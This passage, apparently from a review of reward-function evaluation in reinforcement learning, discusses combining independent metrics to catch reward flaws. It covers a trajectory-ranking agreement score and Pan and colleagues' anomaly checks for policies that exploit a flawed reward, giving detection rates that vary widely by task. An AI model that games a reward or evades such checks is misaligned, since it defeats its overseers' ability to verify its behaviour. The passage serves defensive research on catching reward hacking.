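When a metric misses some flaws, a second metric, built differently, is needed to catch them. In the example with five learners, a second metric that catches half of the flaws the first one misses would cut the probability of missing a flaw from 0.15 to 0.075. The probability that the reward is wrong would then fall from 13% to 7%. Adding more learners could not lower it that far.

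Muslimani and colleagues score how well a reward function agrees with a person's ranking of trajectories. This score could serve as the second metric because it doesn't depend on how well any learner trains. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, as long as the trajectories come from the same distribution of starting states. But the score can detect an exploit only if one of the ranked trajectories contains it, so the set should include behaviour from the strongest agents in the test.

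Pan and colleagues tried a check that needs no score for the task. They measured how differently a new policy acts from a trusted policy with acceptable performance in the same situations. For each version of the check, they estimated how often a problematic policy looks more unusual than an acceptable one, where 50% is no better than guessing. One version reached 89% in a traffic task but only 45% in the COVID-19 task. Another reached 88% in the COVID-19 task but 57% in a different traffic task.
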